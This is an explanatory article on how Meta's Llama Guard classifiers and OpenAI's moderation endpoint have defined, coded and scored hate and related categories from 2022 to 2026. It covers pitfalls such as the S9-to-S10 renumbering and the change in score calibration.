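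MLCommons had just run into the problem that Meta describes. The v0.5 benchmark used Llama Guard 1 to classify chatbots' responses as safe or unsafe. When three human annotators checked a sample of 660 responses that Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe, the majority agreed with it on only 358, or 54%. Some of those errors would have occurred with any taxonomy, and the sample was too small for MLCommons to break the results down by hazard. Still, it makes sense to want a classifier trained on the benchmark's own categories.

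Meta's model card defines hate (S9) with the MLCommons sentence, adding the glossary's list. But MLCommons made physical harm a subcategory of hate, while Meta put hate-motivated violent crimes in S1. A call for violence against a minority could therefore count towards the benchmark's hate score while the classifier labelled it a violent crime. The definition on Meta's prompt-format page departs further from the MLCommons definition by adding a sentence on stereotypes.

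Meta also left out two of the 13 categories, elections and defamation, because a classifier would need current factual information to judge whether a claim was false. That decision is reasonable and doesn't affect the hate category.

A larger weakness is that the standard was a draft. Vidgen and colleagues write that v0.5 "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems" and that the taxonomy would need frequent updates.

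*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the benchmark's developers found risks that could give people a false sense of safety. MLCommons released a revised version later in 2024, so Llama Guard 2 matched the current standard for less than a year.

MLCommons lists OpenAI among the organizations that contributed to the working group, but the moderation model OpenAI released in September 2024 kept the company's own categories, including hate and hate/threatening. Meta encourages developers to fine-tune Llama Guard 2 for their own policies. This is useful for developers with unusual needs, but it makes their classifiers harder to compare with others.

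The change also made Meta's two versions harder to compare. Meta notes that Llama Guard 1 does worse on the new test set because it was trained on six categories and the test covers eleven. A developer who upgraded in April 2024 had the same difficulty with old logs, because O1 flags from March can be sorted into hate and violence only by going back to the messages.

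## Did the hate category change again in Llama Guard 3 and 4?

Meta kept its written definition of hate in Llama Guard 3 and 4. It changed the category's code from S9 to S10 and much else, including the base models and the training data.

Meta's card for Llama Guard 2 defines hate as demeaning or dehumanizing people based on any of eleven listed characteristics. This definition, including the list, appears word for word in the Llama Guard 3 8B card on Microsoft's site and in Meta's cards for *Llama Guard 3 1B*, *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*, and *Llama Guard 4 12B*.

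The definitions of violent and non-violent crimes are also unchanged, so a threat to burn a Muslim family out of their home can still fall under S1, S2 and hate.

Meta also kept the longer description of hate that developers can add to the prompt. The Llama Guard 4 version, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, matches the one on Meta's page for Llama Guard 2. Both include a sentence about negative stereotypes that is missing from the model cards, so the longer description and the model cards' definition have differed for three generations.

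Meta may have left the hate definition unchanged because it was satisfied with it, or because nobody looked at it again. It evidently copied at least part of the text from one version to the next. The Llama Guard 4 page introduces its list as the categories that Llama Guard 3 was trained on, and its weapons entry begins "I models should not create content", a typo that also appears on Meta's prompt-format page for Llama Guard 3.

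### Why hate moved from S9 to S10

Meta added a defamation category in Llama Guard 3 and put it fifth in the list, which pushed every later category down by one.

| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 to S4 | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation | The same |
| S5 | Specialized advice | Defamation |
| S6 | Privacy | Specialized advice |
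| S7 | Intellectual property | Privacy |
| S8 | Indiscriminate weapons | Intellectual property |
| S9 | **Hate** | Indiscriminate weapons |
| S10 | Suicide and self-harm | **Hate** |
| S11 | Sexual content | Suicide and self-harm |
| S12 | Not used | Sexual content |
| S13 | Not used | Elections |
| S14 | Not used | Code interpreter abuse (Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4 only) |

Meta added the other two new categories at the end of the list, so they didn't change the existing numbers. Hate would still be S9 if Meta had added defamation at the end too. Meta doesn't explain the order, and it didn't take the numbers from MLCommons, since Vidgen and colleagues list hate seventh.

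*aiXamine* (2025), a paper on a platform for testing language models, describes Llama Guard 3's taxonomy as identical to Llama Guard 2's with three new categories. That is right about the definitions, but someone who read only that description could easily miss that the old codes no longer work.

Suppose a company checks the same number of messages with Llama Guard 2 in June and Llama Guard 3 in August. To isolate the effect of the codes, assume that users write the same things in both months and the two models judge them identically. The company's dashboard still labels the codes with their old names.

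| Name on the dashboard | Code | June | August | What the August figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | S8 | 10 | 40 | Intellectual property |
| Hate | S9 | 300 | 10 | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Suicide and self-harm | S10 | 120 | 300 | Hate |
| Sexual content | S11 | 200 | 120 | Suicide and self-harm |
| No name | S12 | 0 | 200 | Sexual content |

The dashboard shows hate falling 97% and suicide and self-harm rising 150%, though neither actually changed. An analyst would probably investigate changes that large, but might not notice them on a smaller platform that normally gets a dozen flags in each category.

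Errors in automated responses can do more harm than errors in a chart. If the company sends a helpline number to anyone whose message gets an S10 flag, it will start sending the number to people who post racist abuse and stop sending it to people who write about suicide.

Settings that refer to codes can fail in the same way. The sample code on Meta's 1B card lets a developer exclude a category by its code. If a developer had excluded S9 because a separate system handled hate, carrying that setting over would exclude the weapons category and leave hate on.

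If the company recorded which model produced each flag, it can easily relabel the hate flags in its old logs by changing S9 from Llama Guard 2 to S10. Without that record, an S9 flag from the months around an upgrade could mean either hate or weapons. Moving from Llama Guard 3 to 4 doesn't cause this problem because the codes match, so Meta's description of Llama Guard 4 as a "drop-in replacement" for the 8B and vision models is accurate as far as the codes go.

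### Different models, same definition

The two text-only versions of Llama Guard 3, 8B and 1B, have the same definition of hate and the same code for it, but they perform differently. Meta made the 1B model by cutting down a small Llama 3.2 model and training it partly to imitate the 8B model's output probabilities. On Meta's English test, the 1B model wrongly flagged 9.0% of safe items and the 8B model 4.0%. In Hindi, they differed mainly in overall accuracy, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.680 for the 1B model and 0.871 for the 8B model. These figures cover all categories, but the models probably differ on hate too.

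Llama Guard 4 has a new base model as well. Meta reports that on its in-house English test, the model caught 69% of unsafe responses, four percentage points more than Llama Guard 3 8B. It wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, three points fewer. The two models must have classified some responses differently under the same written policy. Meta doesn't report how many of those responses involved hate.

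**Training labels.** Red teamers at Meta labelled the data for Llama Guard 1. For Llama Guard 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta wrote prompts meant to stop a language model from refusing harmful requests, then had Llama 3 label the responses. People and Llama 3 both helped clean the data. Meta found human labels slightly better for users' prompts, especially borderline ones. Either people or Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, labelled the data for the vision model.

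Deciding whether a joke about deaf people "demeans" them takes judgement, and some of the hate labels now come from a language model. Meta doesn't say what share of the labels that is or how often people disagreed with the model's labels.

To reduce false alarms, Meta also added harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, which could include questions about the history of a racial slur. If enough of the prompts were like that, Llama Guard 3 would flag less discussion of hate than Llama Guard 2 did, without any change to the definition.

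Meta lists Llama Guard 2 as an English model. Llama Guard 3 8B also supports French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Both versions' definitions of hate cover a Hindi caste slur used to demean someone, but the newer model is more likely to recognise it. A platform with many Indian users could therefore flag more hate after upgrading, even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

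Llama Guard still catches fewer unsafe responses in the other languages than in English. On Meta's tests, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 93.1% in English and 80.5% in the other languages. Llama Guard 4, which Meta tested on different data, caught 69% in English and 43% in the other languages.

The vision model and Llama Guard 4 can judge text together with an image. For example, "Time to call the exterminator" is harmless under a photo of a wasps' nest but dehumanizing under a photo of refugees. The definition always covered the second message, but earlier versions could not detect it because they processed only the text, which is the same in both cases.

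Meta's vision model caught 91.6% of unsafe responses on its test set but only 62.3% of unsafe prompts. Meta attributes the lower figure to ambiguity, such as when someone asks how to buy "this" with a picture of several objects. Neither the vision model nor Llama Guard 4 is meant to judge an image by itself. Meta also says that Llama Guard 4 doesn't support images made with generative AI, which excludes a lot of the hateful imagery that a platform might see today.

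*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports results for hate separately. In Meta's tests with English prompts, Llama Guard 3 reduced the number of hateful responses from Llama 3 405B by 36% when it checked only the users' prompts, by 82% when it checked only the responses, and by 91% when it checked both.

A likely reason for the gap is that a request for jokes about Poles may not demean anyone, while the jokes do. The definition also begins with the word "responses". But the sample may have been tiny. Eleven is the smallest number of hateful responses that fits all three percentages (4, 9 and 10 out of 11), and several other categories fit similarly small totals. With only eleven, a difference of one response would change each percentage by nine points.

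### Can Defamation and Elections take items from hate?

Llama Guard 3 was the first version to include categories for defamation and elections. Meta had left both out of Llama Guard 2 because they may need up-to-date knowledge. It still warns about this on the Llama Guard 3 card and doesn't explain why it added them.

The Defamation category covers verifiably false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation. The sentence "Councillor Khan stole the charity money, like any Muslim would" demeans Muslims, so it is hate in every version from Llama Guard 2 onwards. If Khan is alive and innocent, it is also defamation in Llama Guard 3 and 4. The model can output S5 (Defamation), S10 (Hate) or both, and Meta gives no order of priority.

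A false story that only hints at prejudice is more likely to move from hate to Defamation. Someone might write that Khan has secretly promised to close the town's churches. That doesn't insult Muslims as such, but a labeller who was sure it was harmful might have stretched Llama Guard 2's hate category (S9) to cover it, because that version had no Defamation category.

The Elections category (S13) covers false information about how, when or where to vote. A message giving residents of a Somali neighbourhood the wrong voting day targets an ethnic group without demeaning it, so it belongs under S13 rather than hate. Llama Guard 2 had no category that clearly fit such a message.

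The definition of hate is the same in all these cases, but the number of hate flags could fall because borderline items can now be assigned to the newer categories instead. The effect is probably small, since most hate speech makes no checkable claim about a named person or an election. Measuring it would require category labels for the same items from before and after Meta expanded the taxonomy, and Meta hasn't published those.

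### Does "MLCommons-aligned" still mean the same thing?

Meta describes both Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 as aligned with the MLCommons hazard taxonomy, but the taxonomy has changed since Meta adopted it.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B card links the phrase to v0.5, the draft from April 2024. The Llama Guard 4 card links it to a paper on AILuminate v1.0, the benchmark that replaced the draft, but Meta did not update the categories to match. AILuminate's twelve hazards do not include Elections, which was one of v0.5's thirteen. Llama Guard 4 still has Elections as S13 and still uses the hate sentence Meta took from v0.5.

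AILuminate also has a hate category, but it may not define hate the same way Llama Guard does. Besides listing categories, MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* includes guidelines for deciding whether a response is a violation, which specialised evaluator models apply. Meta doesn't say that it labelled Llama Guard 4's training data under those guidelines. Much of that data came from Llama Guard 3, so part of it must predate the new benchmark.

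Later revisions have mainly added languages and kinds of test to the benchmark, which still covers twelve hazards. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that version 1.1 covers English and French and leaves out hazards that appear only in longer conversations, such as bias. MLCommons now lists safety tests in English, French and Chinese, along with tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

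From the label "MLCommons-aligned", a developer can learn roughly which categories to expect, but not much about what the model counts as hate. Mozilla.ai's documentation for a tool that runs Llama Guard also uses the MLCommons name loosely. It refers to a "14-category MLCommons hazard taxonomy", although MLCommons never had fourteen categories and Meta added Code Interpreter Abuse itself. A developer who wants Llama Guard's hate flags to match AILuminate's verdicts should check a sample against the AILuminate guidelines before relying on the label.

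### Did Meta's 2025 rules on hateful conduct affect Llama Guard 4?

In January 2025, Meta rewrote the hate speech policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". The new rules permitted some statements that the old ones had prohibited, including allegations of mental illness or abnormality based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta justified allowing these allegations by pointing to political and religious debate.

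Meta released Llama Guard 4 less than four months later, but its published definition of hate does not reflect the new Facebook rules. The definition adds no exception and still lists sexual orientation and gender identity. "Gay people are mentally ill" demeans people because of their sexual orientation, so on a plain reading it violates S10. The MLCommons draft by Vidgen and colleagues supports that reading, because its examples of demeaning speech include remarks about mental capacity. A user could therefore post the sentence on Facebook under the new rules, while a chatbot that produced it would violate the Llama Guard policy.

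This may not be an oversight, because platform rules govern what people may say to each other, while Llama Guard mainly helps developers control what a chatbot says. Meta had also said that its first taxonomy didn't necessarily reflect its internal policies. Llama Guard's list of protected characteristics probably came from Meta's platform rules, but a change to those rules doesn't automatically carry over to Llama Guard.

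The 2025 rules could still have affected the model, because Meta could have relabelled some training examples without changing the published definition. The evidence doesn't suggest that it did, since Meta says it trained Llama Guard 4 on data from the two larger Llama Guard 3 models plus new multi-image and multilingual examples, and doesn't mention relabelling hate. Someone could test this by giving Llama Guard 3 and 4 statements that the 2025 rules newly allowed and similar insults that the rules still prohibit. If Llama Guard 4 were more lenient only on the newly allowed statements, that would be some evidence that the rules affected it. If it were more lenient on both sets, the new base model would be a likelier cause.

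## How did OpenAI first define hate and hate/threatening?

OpenAI released its moderation endpoint on 10 August 2022, sixteen months before Meta released Llama Guard 1. From the start, the endpoint had separate labels for hate and violence, and another label, hate/threatening, for hateful content that also involves violence.

OpenAI published two slightly different sets of definitions that month. The full taxonomy is in the paper by Markov and colleagues, which OpenAI first posted alongside the endpoint. The developer documentation had a shorter version.

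### The four subcategories

Markov and colleagues define hateful content as threatening, insulting, derogatory or otherwise abusive content that targets "specific chosen groups", or their members, because of their group identity. They list four subcategories, only two of which count as violations.

| Code | What it covers | Violation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | Hateful content that calls for violence or makes threats | Yes | "Kill all [group]" |
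| H1 | Derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | Yes | "[Group] are dishonest" |
| H0.a | Neutral statements that refer to group identity | No | "My neighbours are Sikh" |
| H0.b | Hate speech in context, such as a quotation for commentary | No | An article that quotes a racist speech to criticise it |

The first two examples come from the paper. Markov and colleagues don't attach codes to them, but they clearly fit H2 and H1.

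The exemption for quotations depends on why the person is quoting. Someone who posts a racist speech and adds "finally, the truth" supports a hateful statement, so the post is H1. An annotator who sees only the quotation can't tell whether it is H1 or H0.b.

Some hateful content doesn't fit neatly into either prohibited subcategory. "Nobody from that caste should eat in this restaurant" is surely abusive, but it contains no stereotype or threat. Annotators probably put such cases under H1. The choice wouldn't have affected the model's output, because H1 has no score of its own and counts as hate.

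### Why OpenAI used subcategories

Markov and colleagues give two reasons for separating hate/threatening from hate. One is that hateful posts differ in severity, and a call to kill a group can have different repercussions from a claim that the group is dishonest. A platform might suspend an account and alert the police over the first, but only hide the second. With a single hate label, its staff would have to read every flagged post to tell the two apart.

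The other reason is that subcategories can reduce disagreement between annotators. Two people might disagree on whether "[group] are dishonest" is hateful, but they would probably agree that it is a derogatory stereotype. This is plausible, but the paper has no figures for how much disagreement fell.

H2 overlaps with the violence category, which covers threats and support for violence, so "Kill all [group]" fits both. Markov and colleagues wanted categories to overlap as little as possible, but they let annotators give one item several labels. Meta handled the same overlap in Llama Guard 1 by merging hate and violence. OpenAI's approach kept more information, since a developer can combine two flags but can't split a merged one without rereading the messages.

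### The definitions for developers

The shorter definitions appear in OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022), a page that OpenAI last updated the day before the launch. They differ from the paper's definitions in several ways.

| | Paper | Public definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hate: what the content does | Threatens, insults, derogates or otherwise abuses | "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" |
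| Hate: who is protected | "specific chosen groups" | People attacked for any of eight characteristics: caste, disability, ethnicity, gender, nationality, race, religion or sexual orientation |
| Hate/threatening | Hateful content that calls for violence or makes threats | Hate that also includes violence or "serious harm" towards the group |
| Permitted content | Neutral mentions; quotation for commentary | None listed |

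The phrase "specific chosen groups" doesn't specify which groups OpenAI chose. The public definition lists eight characteristics, and the list is closed because nothing in it marks them as examples. An insult aimed at pensioners is therefore not hate under the public definition, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it would count. OpenAI's list included caste about twenty months before Meta added it to Llama Guard's.

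Not all of the training data followed this list. Markov and colleagues show a training example from HateCheck, a public set of tests for hate speech classifiers. The example is a question about why all immigrants are repulsive, and it is labeled hateful. Immigration status isn't among the eight characteristics. An annotator could stretch nationality to cover it, but many immigrants hold the nationality of the country they live in. The model may have learned to flag hate against a group that the published definition leaves out.

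The two versions of hate/threatening also differ. A post that celebrates a past massacre of a minority fits the public definition because it includes violence towards the group, but it may not fit the paper's, because it may not call for violence or threaten anyone. A promise to get every member of the group sacked fits the paper's version because it is a threat, but it fits the public one only if losing a job counts as "serious harm".

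The public wording is harder to apply to milder content. Anyone who has read about derogatory stereotypes in the paper would easily recognize "[Group] are dishonest" as a violation, but a developer who has read only the public definition of hate, content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate", might reasonably think the sentence is prejudiced but not hateful.

### How the labels became scores

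The model has five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories, including H2, which became hate/threatening.

Markov and colleagues started from a small GPT model and replaced its last layer with eight small networks, called heads. Each head turns the same internal representation of the text into a score for one category. They found that this design avoided interference between categories better than a single network with eight outputs, and needed fewer parameters.

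Anything that is hate/threatening is by definition also hate, but nothing in the architecture enforces this. The heads are separate, so their outputs can be inconsistent. Apidog's *Open AI (ChatGPT)*, a copy of OpenAI's API reference, includes a sample response in which the first public model, text-moderation-001, flagged the text "I want to kill them." for hate/threatening and violence but not for hate, which scored 0.227.

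That result doesn't make sense whatever "them" refers to. Both hate flags should be on if it means a protected group, and neither should be on if it means the speaker's noisy neighbours.

A developer who counted only the hate flag in 2022 would have missed this message. Adding the hate and hate/threatening counts would count a message with both flags twice. It is safer to count messages that have at least one of the two flags.

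An undated copy of OpenAI's early guide, *适度* (the Chinese title means roughly "moderation"), warns developers that the model's scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". A hate score of 0.6 meant the model was more confident than at 0.4, but not that 60% of such messages were hateful.

### The categories at launch

The launch post, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), presents an endpoint that checks whether text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. It doesn't mention harassment, which a footnote in the 2022 version of the paper describes as "currently under further improvement".

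The early guide lists the seven categories that remained: hate, hate/threatening, self-harm, sexual, sexual/minors, violence and violence/graphic. A printout of OpenAI's guide from 1 March 2023 still lists the same seven for text-moderation-001, so the format lasted at least half a year.

Markov and colleagues don't say what was wrong with the harassment category, but poor accuracy is a good guess. On real traffic, the best AUPRC for harassment was 0.482, against 0.843 for hate. But OpenAI released the graphic violence category, which scored only slightly higher at 0.533, so there may have been other reasons too.

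The endpoint at first had no harassment category, so it had no obvious place for personal abuse. An insult like "You're a worthless idiot" doesn't attack anyone's race or religion. The violence category included content that "celebrates the suffering or humiliation of others", which might have caught some cruel messages, but an ordinary insult would have passed. OpenAI added a harassment category in 2023.

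### Finding enough hate to learn from

Annotators labelled 0.17% of randomly selected samples from OpenAI's traffic as hate and 0.03% as threatening hate. Random sampling would therefore be a very slow way to build a training set, since someone who read 10,000 messages would find about 17 hateful ones, perhaps three of them threatening.

Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps to choose what people label next. They repeated three steps:

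1. They took a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal information, and scored every item with the latest model.
2. They selected some items at random, some from those with high scores in a category, and some from those with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain.
3. They combined these selections, adjusted the mix to make it more varied, and sent the result to annotators.

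The researchers compared active learning with purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds. In each round, the researchers scored 500,000 items and chose about 2,000 to label. Active learning raised the share of hate to 3.09%, about 18 times the random rate, and the share of threatening hate to 0.67%, about 22 times the random rate.

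The multiplier for threatening hate is less certain than it looks. If the percentages cover all three rounds, random selection found about two threatening items among 6,000, while active learning found about 40. One more or one fewer in the random sample would have changed the multiplier to roughly 13 or 40. Elsewhere, Markov and colleagues put threatening hate at 0.017% of user prompts, and they don't explain why this differs from the rate in the random sample. The evidence that active learning finds more harmful content overall is much stronger, because it found at least ten times as much as random selection in every category.

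However, two of the three active learning selection methods depend on the current model's scores, so hate that the model confidently scores as harmless can get into the training data only through random selection. Coded hate is the kind most likely to be left out.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) later audited five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, with more than five million queries. All five missed too much implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs and often doesn't name the group. One example from the paper is a claim that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. The audit doesn't show that active learning caused the problem, which also affected the other companies' services.

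### Checking the annotators

Because hate was rare, it was also hard to tell whether annotators were labeling well. An annotator who marked everything as harmless would be right about hate in 99.8% of random messages.

Markov and colleagues instead checked ten items per category that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the model scored above 50%. The first ten could reveal the annotators' false alarms, and the second ten the violations they had missed. OpenAI's own auditors labelled these items, and the researchers used those labels to calculate the annotators' F1 score.

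They also used models to look for labelling mistakes. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had it score the other half. Where the model disagreed with the existing label, auditors checked a random portion of the cases. If more than 30% of the labels they checked were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed items.

These checks make labels more consistent with the auditors' view of hate, but not necessarily correct. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that people's backgrounds affect what they consider hateful, and that settling disagreements by majority vote can override the views of annotators from minorities.

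### Why the model flagged "black women."

Markov and colleagues use the term counterfactual bias for the early model's error with "black women." The term means that the model's answer depends on which group the text mentions when it shouldn't. Their testers found a related error with the word "black". The model tended to give high scores to both "I hate black people!" and "I hate black cats!", though it should have flagged only the first.

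OpenAI tried to correct this with its synthetic examples, which apply the same insults to demographic groups and to objects. The researchers believe the contrast taught the model that neither a group's name nor a negative word makes a sentence hateful by itself, but the combination may.

The table shows the average AUPRC on real traffic as they added data.

| Training data | Hate | Hate/threatening |
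|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.393 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.570 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled examples of real traffic | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The real traffic raised the hate score about twice as much as the synthetic examples did. Public datasets contain many short posts, while OpenAI's traffic included long prompts, so training only on public data gave the model few examples of the kind of text it had to classify.

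The researchers also tried a training method that pushes the model to rely on features common to both kinds of text. With public data alone, it raised the score for threatening hate from 0.393 to 0.643. Once they had labelled real traffic, it barely changed the score for threatening hate and slightly lowered the score for hate, from 0.843 to 0.818.

None of these figures measures bias directly. A higher AUPRC means the model got better overall at ranking hateful text above harmless text, but it could still make mistakes about particular groups. Markov and colleagues say the synthetic data reduced the bias "to some degree", and that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score. They don't report how often the model wrongly flagged harmless mentions of a group before and after the change.

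The model may also have learned from the synthetic sentences that a group's name plus a negative word means hate. "It's a lie that [group] are selfish" contains both but defends the group, and the model would have needed other examples to learn the difference. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five services they audited flagged too much of this counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate, although OpenAI's and Amazon's performed slightly better than the others.

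In its June 2026 information sheet, OpenAI warns that its current model may still have counterfactual bias. The only figures it gives for the effect of the synthetic data are the same 0.417 and 0.551, which are about four years old and which it attributes to an earlier version of the model.

### Data centred on the United States

Markov and colleagues say that much of their data comes from "a US-centric context" and that they designed the taxonomy to fit that context. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested the model on those languages. The warning about US-centric data is in the 2022 version of the paper but not in the shorter 2023 conference version.

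Caste has been on the list of protected characteristics since 2022, but training data that is mostly English text from an American context probably contains few examples of caste abuse, and even fewer in Hindi or Tamil. A developer in India could conclude from the definition that the endpoint covered insults against Dalits, then find that it missed many of them.

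## How did OpenAI's hate categories change from 2023 to 2026?

OpenAI's written definition of hate has covered the same eight characteristics since 2022, and most of the changes have been outside that definition. OpenAI added a harassment category in 2023 and later added a sentence to distinguish it from hate. In 2024, it replaced the model and changed what the scores mean.

### When did harassment arrive?

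OpenAI added the categories harassment and harassment/threatening between March and October 2023. The printout of its guide from 1 March 2023 lists neither. On 21 October, the GitHub user luizmarcus (2023) saved a sample output from the snapshot text-moderation-005 that includes both. The sample has a placeholder where the request's ID should be, so it probably came from OpenAI's documentation.

The entries in OpenAI's *Changelog* begin in October 2023, and none records the addition of the new categories. This is weak evidence that OpenAI added them earlier.

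*Introduction for OpenAI Moderation*, a blog post dated 3 July 2023, narrows the range a little. It shows the endpoint flagging "How to suicide?" for self-harm/intent, one of the four categories that OpenAI added that year. If OpenAI added all four together, harassment was live by early July, but it may have added them in stages. Anyone with saved responses from 2023 can find the date by looking for the first one with a harassment field.

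### Where hate ends and harassment begins

OpenAI defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". Its harassment/threatening category covers harassment that also includes violence or serious harm. The definition of harassment is nearly circular, so developers have to guess how rude a message must be to count.

The hate definition now separates hate from harassment more clearly. It ends with a rule that hateful content aimed at non-protected groups, such as chess players, is harassment. "Chess players are vermin" is therefore harassment, and "Kill all chess players" is harassment/threatening.

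The rule also applies to groups that get much more abuse than chess players. Age, profession and political affiliation aren't on OpenAI's list, so attacks on pensioners, police officers or Republicans count as harassment, not hate, however vicious they are.

The rule excludes hatred of chess players from the hate category, but hatred of Muslims can still count as harassment because the harassment definition covers "any target." "Muslims are vermin" fits both definitions, and the endpoint can return both flags. If it does, adding the hate and harassment counts together would count that message twice.

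Insults aimed at one person can also be hate, because OpenAI's definition doesn't require the target to be a whole group. "You're a worthless idiot" is only harassment, but "You're filth, like every Hindu" is hate because the hostility is based on religion.

### Did the hate category become narrower?

The written definition of hate did not change. The undated copy of OpenAI's early guide, *适度*, has the same eight characteristics but no sentence about chess players. Hatred of chess players never met that definition, and the new sentence only assigns such content to a category that did not exist before.

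The sentence probably predates the 2024 model, because it appears in another undated copy of OpenAI's guide whose table of categories has no column for image support. In that copy, the definition of hate/threatening also repeats the eight characteristics, whereas it had previously mentioned only "the targeted group".

| Text | Hate | Hate/threatening |
|---|---|---|
| Early guide, undated | Eight characteristics | Violence or serious harm towards "the targeted group" |
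| Later guide, undated, probably before September 2024 | The same eight; adds the rule with "e.g., chess players" | Repeats the eight characteristics |
| Information sheet, 2 June 2026 | The same | The same |
| Guide, late August 2026 | The same | The same |
| Guide, late November 2026 | "e.g." becomes "for example" | The same |

The only change to the hate wording that clearly came after the 2024 model is therefore that OpenAI spelled out "e.g." in its guide between August and November 2026.

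OpenAI's annotators may also have separated hate from harassment long before the public definition did. Harassment was one of the five main categories in the 2022 taxonomy, although OpenAI left it out of the first endpoint. Annotators could presumably have labelled an insult to chess players as harassment from the start.

There is some evidence that the range of content the model flags as hate did become narrower. In OpenAI's sample for the first public model, the model flagged "I want to kill them." as hate/threatening. For the launch of the 2024 model, OpenAI used "I want to kill them!" with a photo of a crowd. The 2024 model flagged this as harassment/threatening, with a score of 0.63, and scored it only 0.006 for hate/threatening.

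The newer result fits the definition better because the sentence doesn't mention a protected group. The change may date from 2023. In the text-moderation-005 sample that luizmarcus saved, harassment/threatening is flagged and neither hate category is. If OpenAI used its usual example sentence there, that would be the same change.

One sentence is weak evidence, and the inputs weren't identical. But if the pattern is general, a platform where people often threaten unnamed targets would have had fewer hate/threatening flags and more harassment/threatening flags, even if its users' posts hadn't changed.

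### A new model in September 2024

OpenAI released omni-moderation on 26 September 2024. It is based on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that handles text and images. OpenAI claimed omni-moderation was more accurate than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English.

The new model adds two categories. Illicit covers instructions or advice on wrongdoing, such as how to shoplift, and illicit/violent covers the same for wrongdoing that involves violence. These shouldn't reduce the number of hate flags, because the endpoint scores every category separately. For example, it can flag a request for help burning down a mosque as both hate/threatening and illicit/violent.

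The overall flag is more likely to change. It comes on when the model classifies content as potentially harmful in any way, so a question about shoplifting can now trigger it. A company that used the overall flag as a rough measure of abuse may have seen that measure rise in late 2024 because its users were asking about petty theft.

OpenAI tested the new model against text-moderation-007 in 40 languages. The overall result on its internal test improved by 42%, and results improved in 98% of the languages, which must mean 39 of the 40. In languages with little training data, such as Khmer and Swati, results improved by 70%. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

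Those last figures reflect the old model's weakness as much as the new one's strength. OpenAI's chart uses a weighted AUPRC, which can't exceed 1. If the multiples refer to that measure, the old model scored at most 0.16 in Telugu, 0.18 in Bengali and 0.22 in Marathi. In ten languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Indonesian, the new model did better than the old one did in English.

OpenAI didn't break the language figures down by category, so they don't show how much detection of hate improved. They also come from an internal test set that was deliberately hard. Still, gains this large probably extend to hate to some degree. If so, an Indian platform that upgraded would probably have recorded more caste abuse in Telugu and Marathi, even though the hate category already covered caste.

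### Hate in images

The model accepts images but doesn't check them for hate. At launch, OpenAI supported images in six categories: violence, violence/graphic, sexual and the three kinds of self-harm. It said it was working to add more. More than two years later, OpenAI still marks both hate categories as "Text only".

If someone posts a picture of a Jewish man with a slur printed across it and no caption, the endpoint gives it a hate score of 0 because it treats the slur as part of the image, not as text. If they add the caption "Look who moved in next door", the endpoint scores only the caption for hate, and the caption is harmless by itself.

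The 2024 update added a field to each response that lists which kinds of input each category's score applies to. In OpenAI's sample, which contains text and a photo, the field lists both for violence but only text for hate. A developer who saves this field can tell which posts the model checked for hate, and so avoid mistaking an unchecked image's score of 0 for a clean result.

This also affects hate-flag rates. If a platform sends 1,000 written posts and gets 20 hate flags, its rate is 2%. If it then also sends 1,000 images without text, the rate drops to 1%, even if half the images are racist. The right denominator is the number of posts that contain text. Extracting the words from each image with separate software and sending them as text would help with the printed slur, but not with a hateful drawing.

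### Why new scores matter when the definition stays the same

In its early guide, OpenAI warned developers not to treat scores as probabilities. For the 2024 model, OpenAI said scores are "designed to represent the probability that a piece of content violates the relevant policies", and called such scores calibrated. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the messages it scores at 0.7 are violations.

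This makes scores easier to interpret, but it also means that a score of 0.7 on the new model isn't equivalent to 0.7 on the old one. If a platform ran 1,000 messages through both models and both ranked them in the same order, neither model would be better at telling hate from other content, and only the scale of their scores would differ.

| Messages (invented) | Hateful | Old score | New score |
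|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 900 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The platform removes any message that scores above 0.7 for hate. Under the old model, that is 20 messages, or 2% of the total, and under the new one, 50, or 5%. The platform now catches 43 of the 72 hateful messages, up from 19, but it also removes seven harmless ones, up from one.

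A chart of removals would show a 150% increase in hate. The platform would have to raise its threshold to about 0.9 to remove the same messages as before. It might prefer to remove more messages, but it should make that choice deliberately.

The change can also go the other way. If the old model had given inflated scores, calibration would lower them and the same threshold would remove fewer messages. A forum user replied to OpenAI's launch post with the scores that one unspecified input received from each model:

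| Category | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.697 | 0.880 |
| Hate/threatening | 0.796 | 0.921 |
| Harassment | 0.462 | 0.893 |
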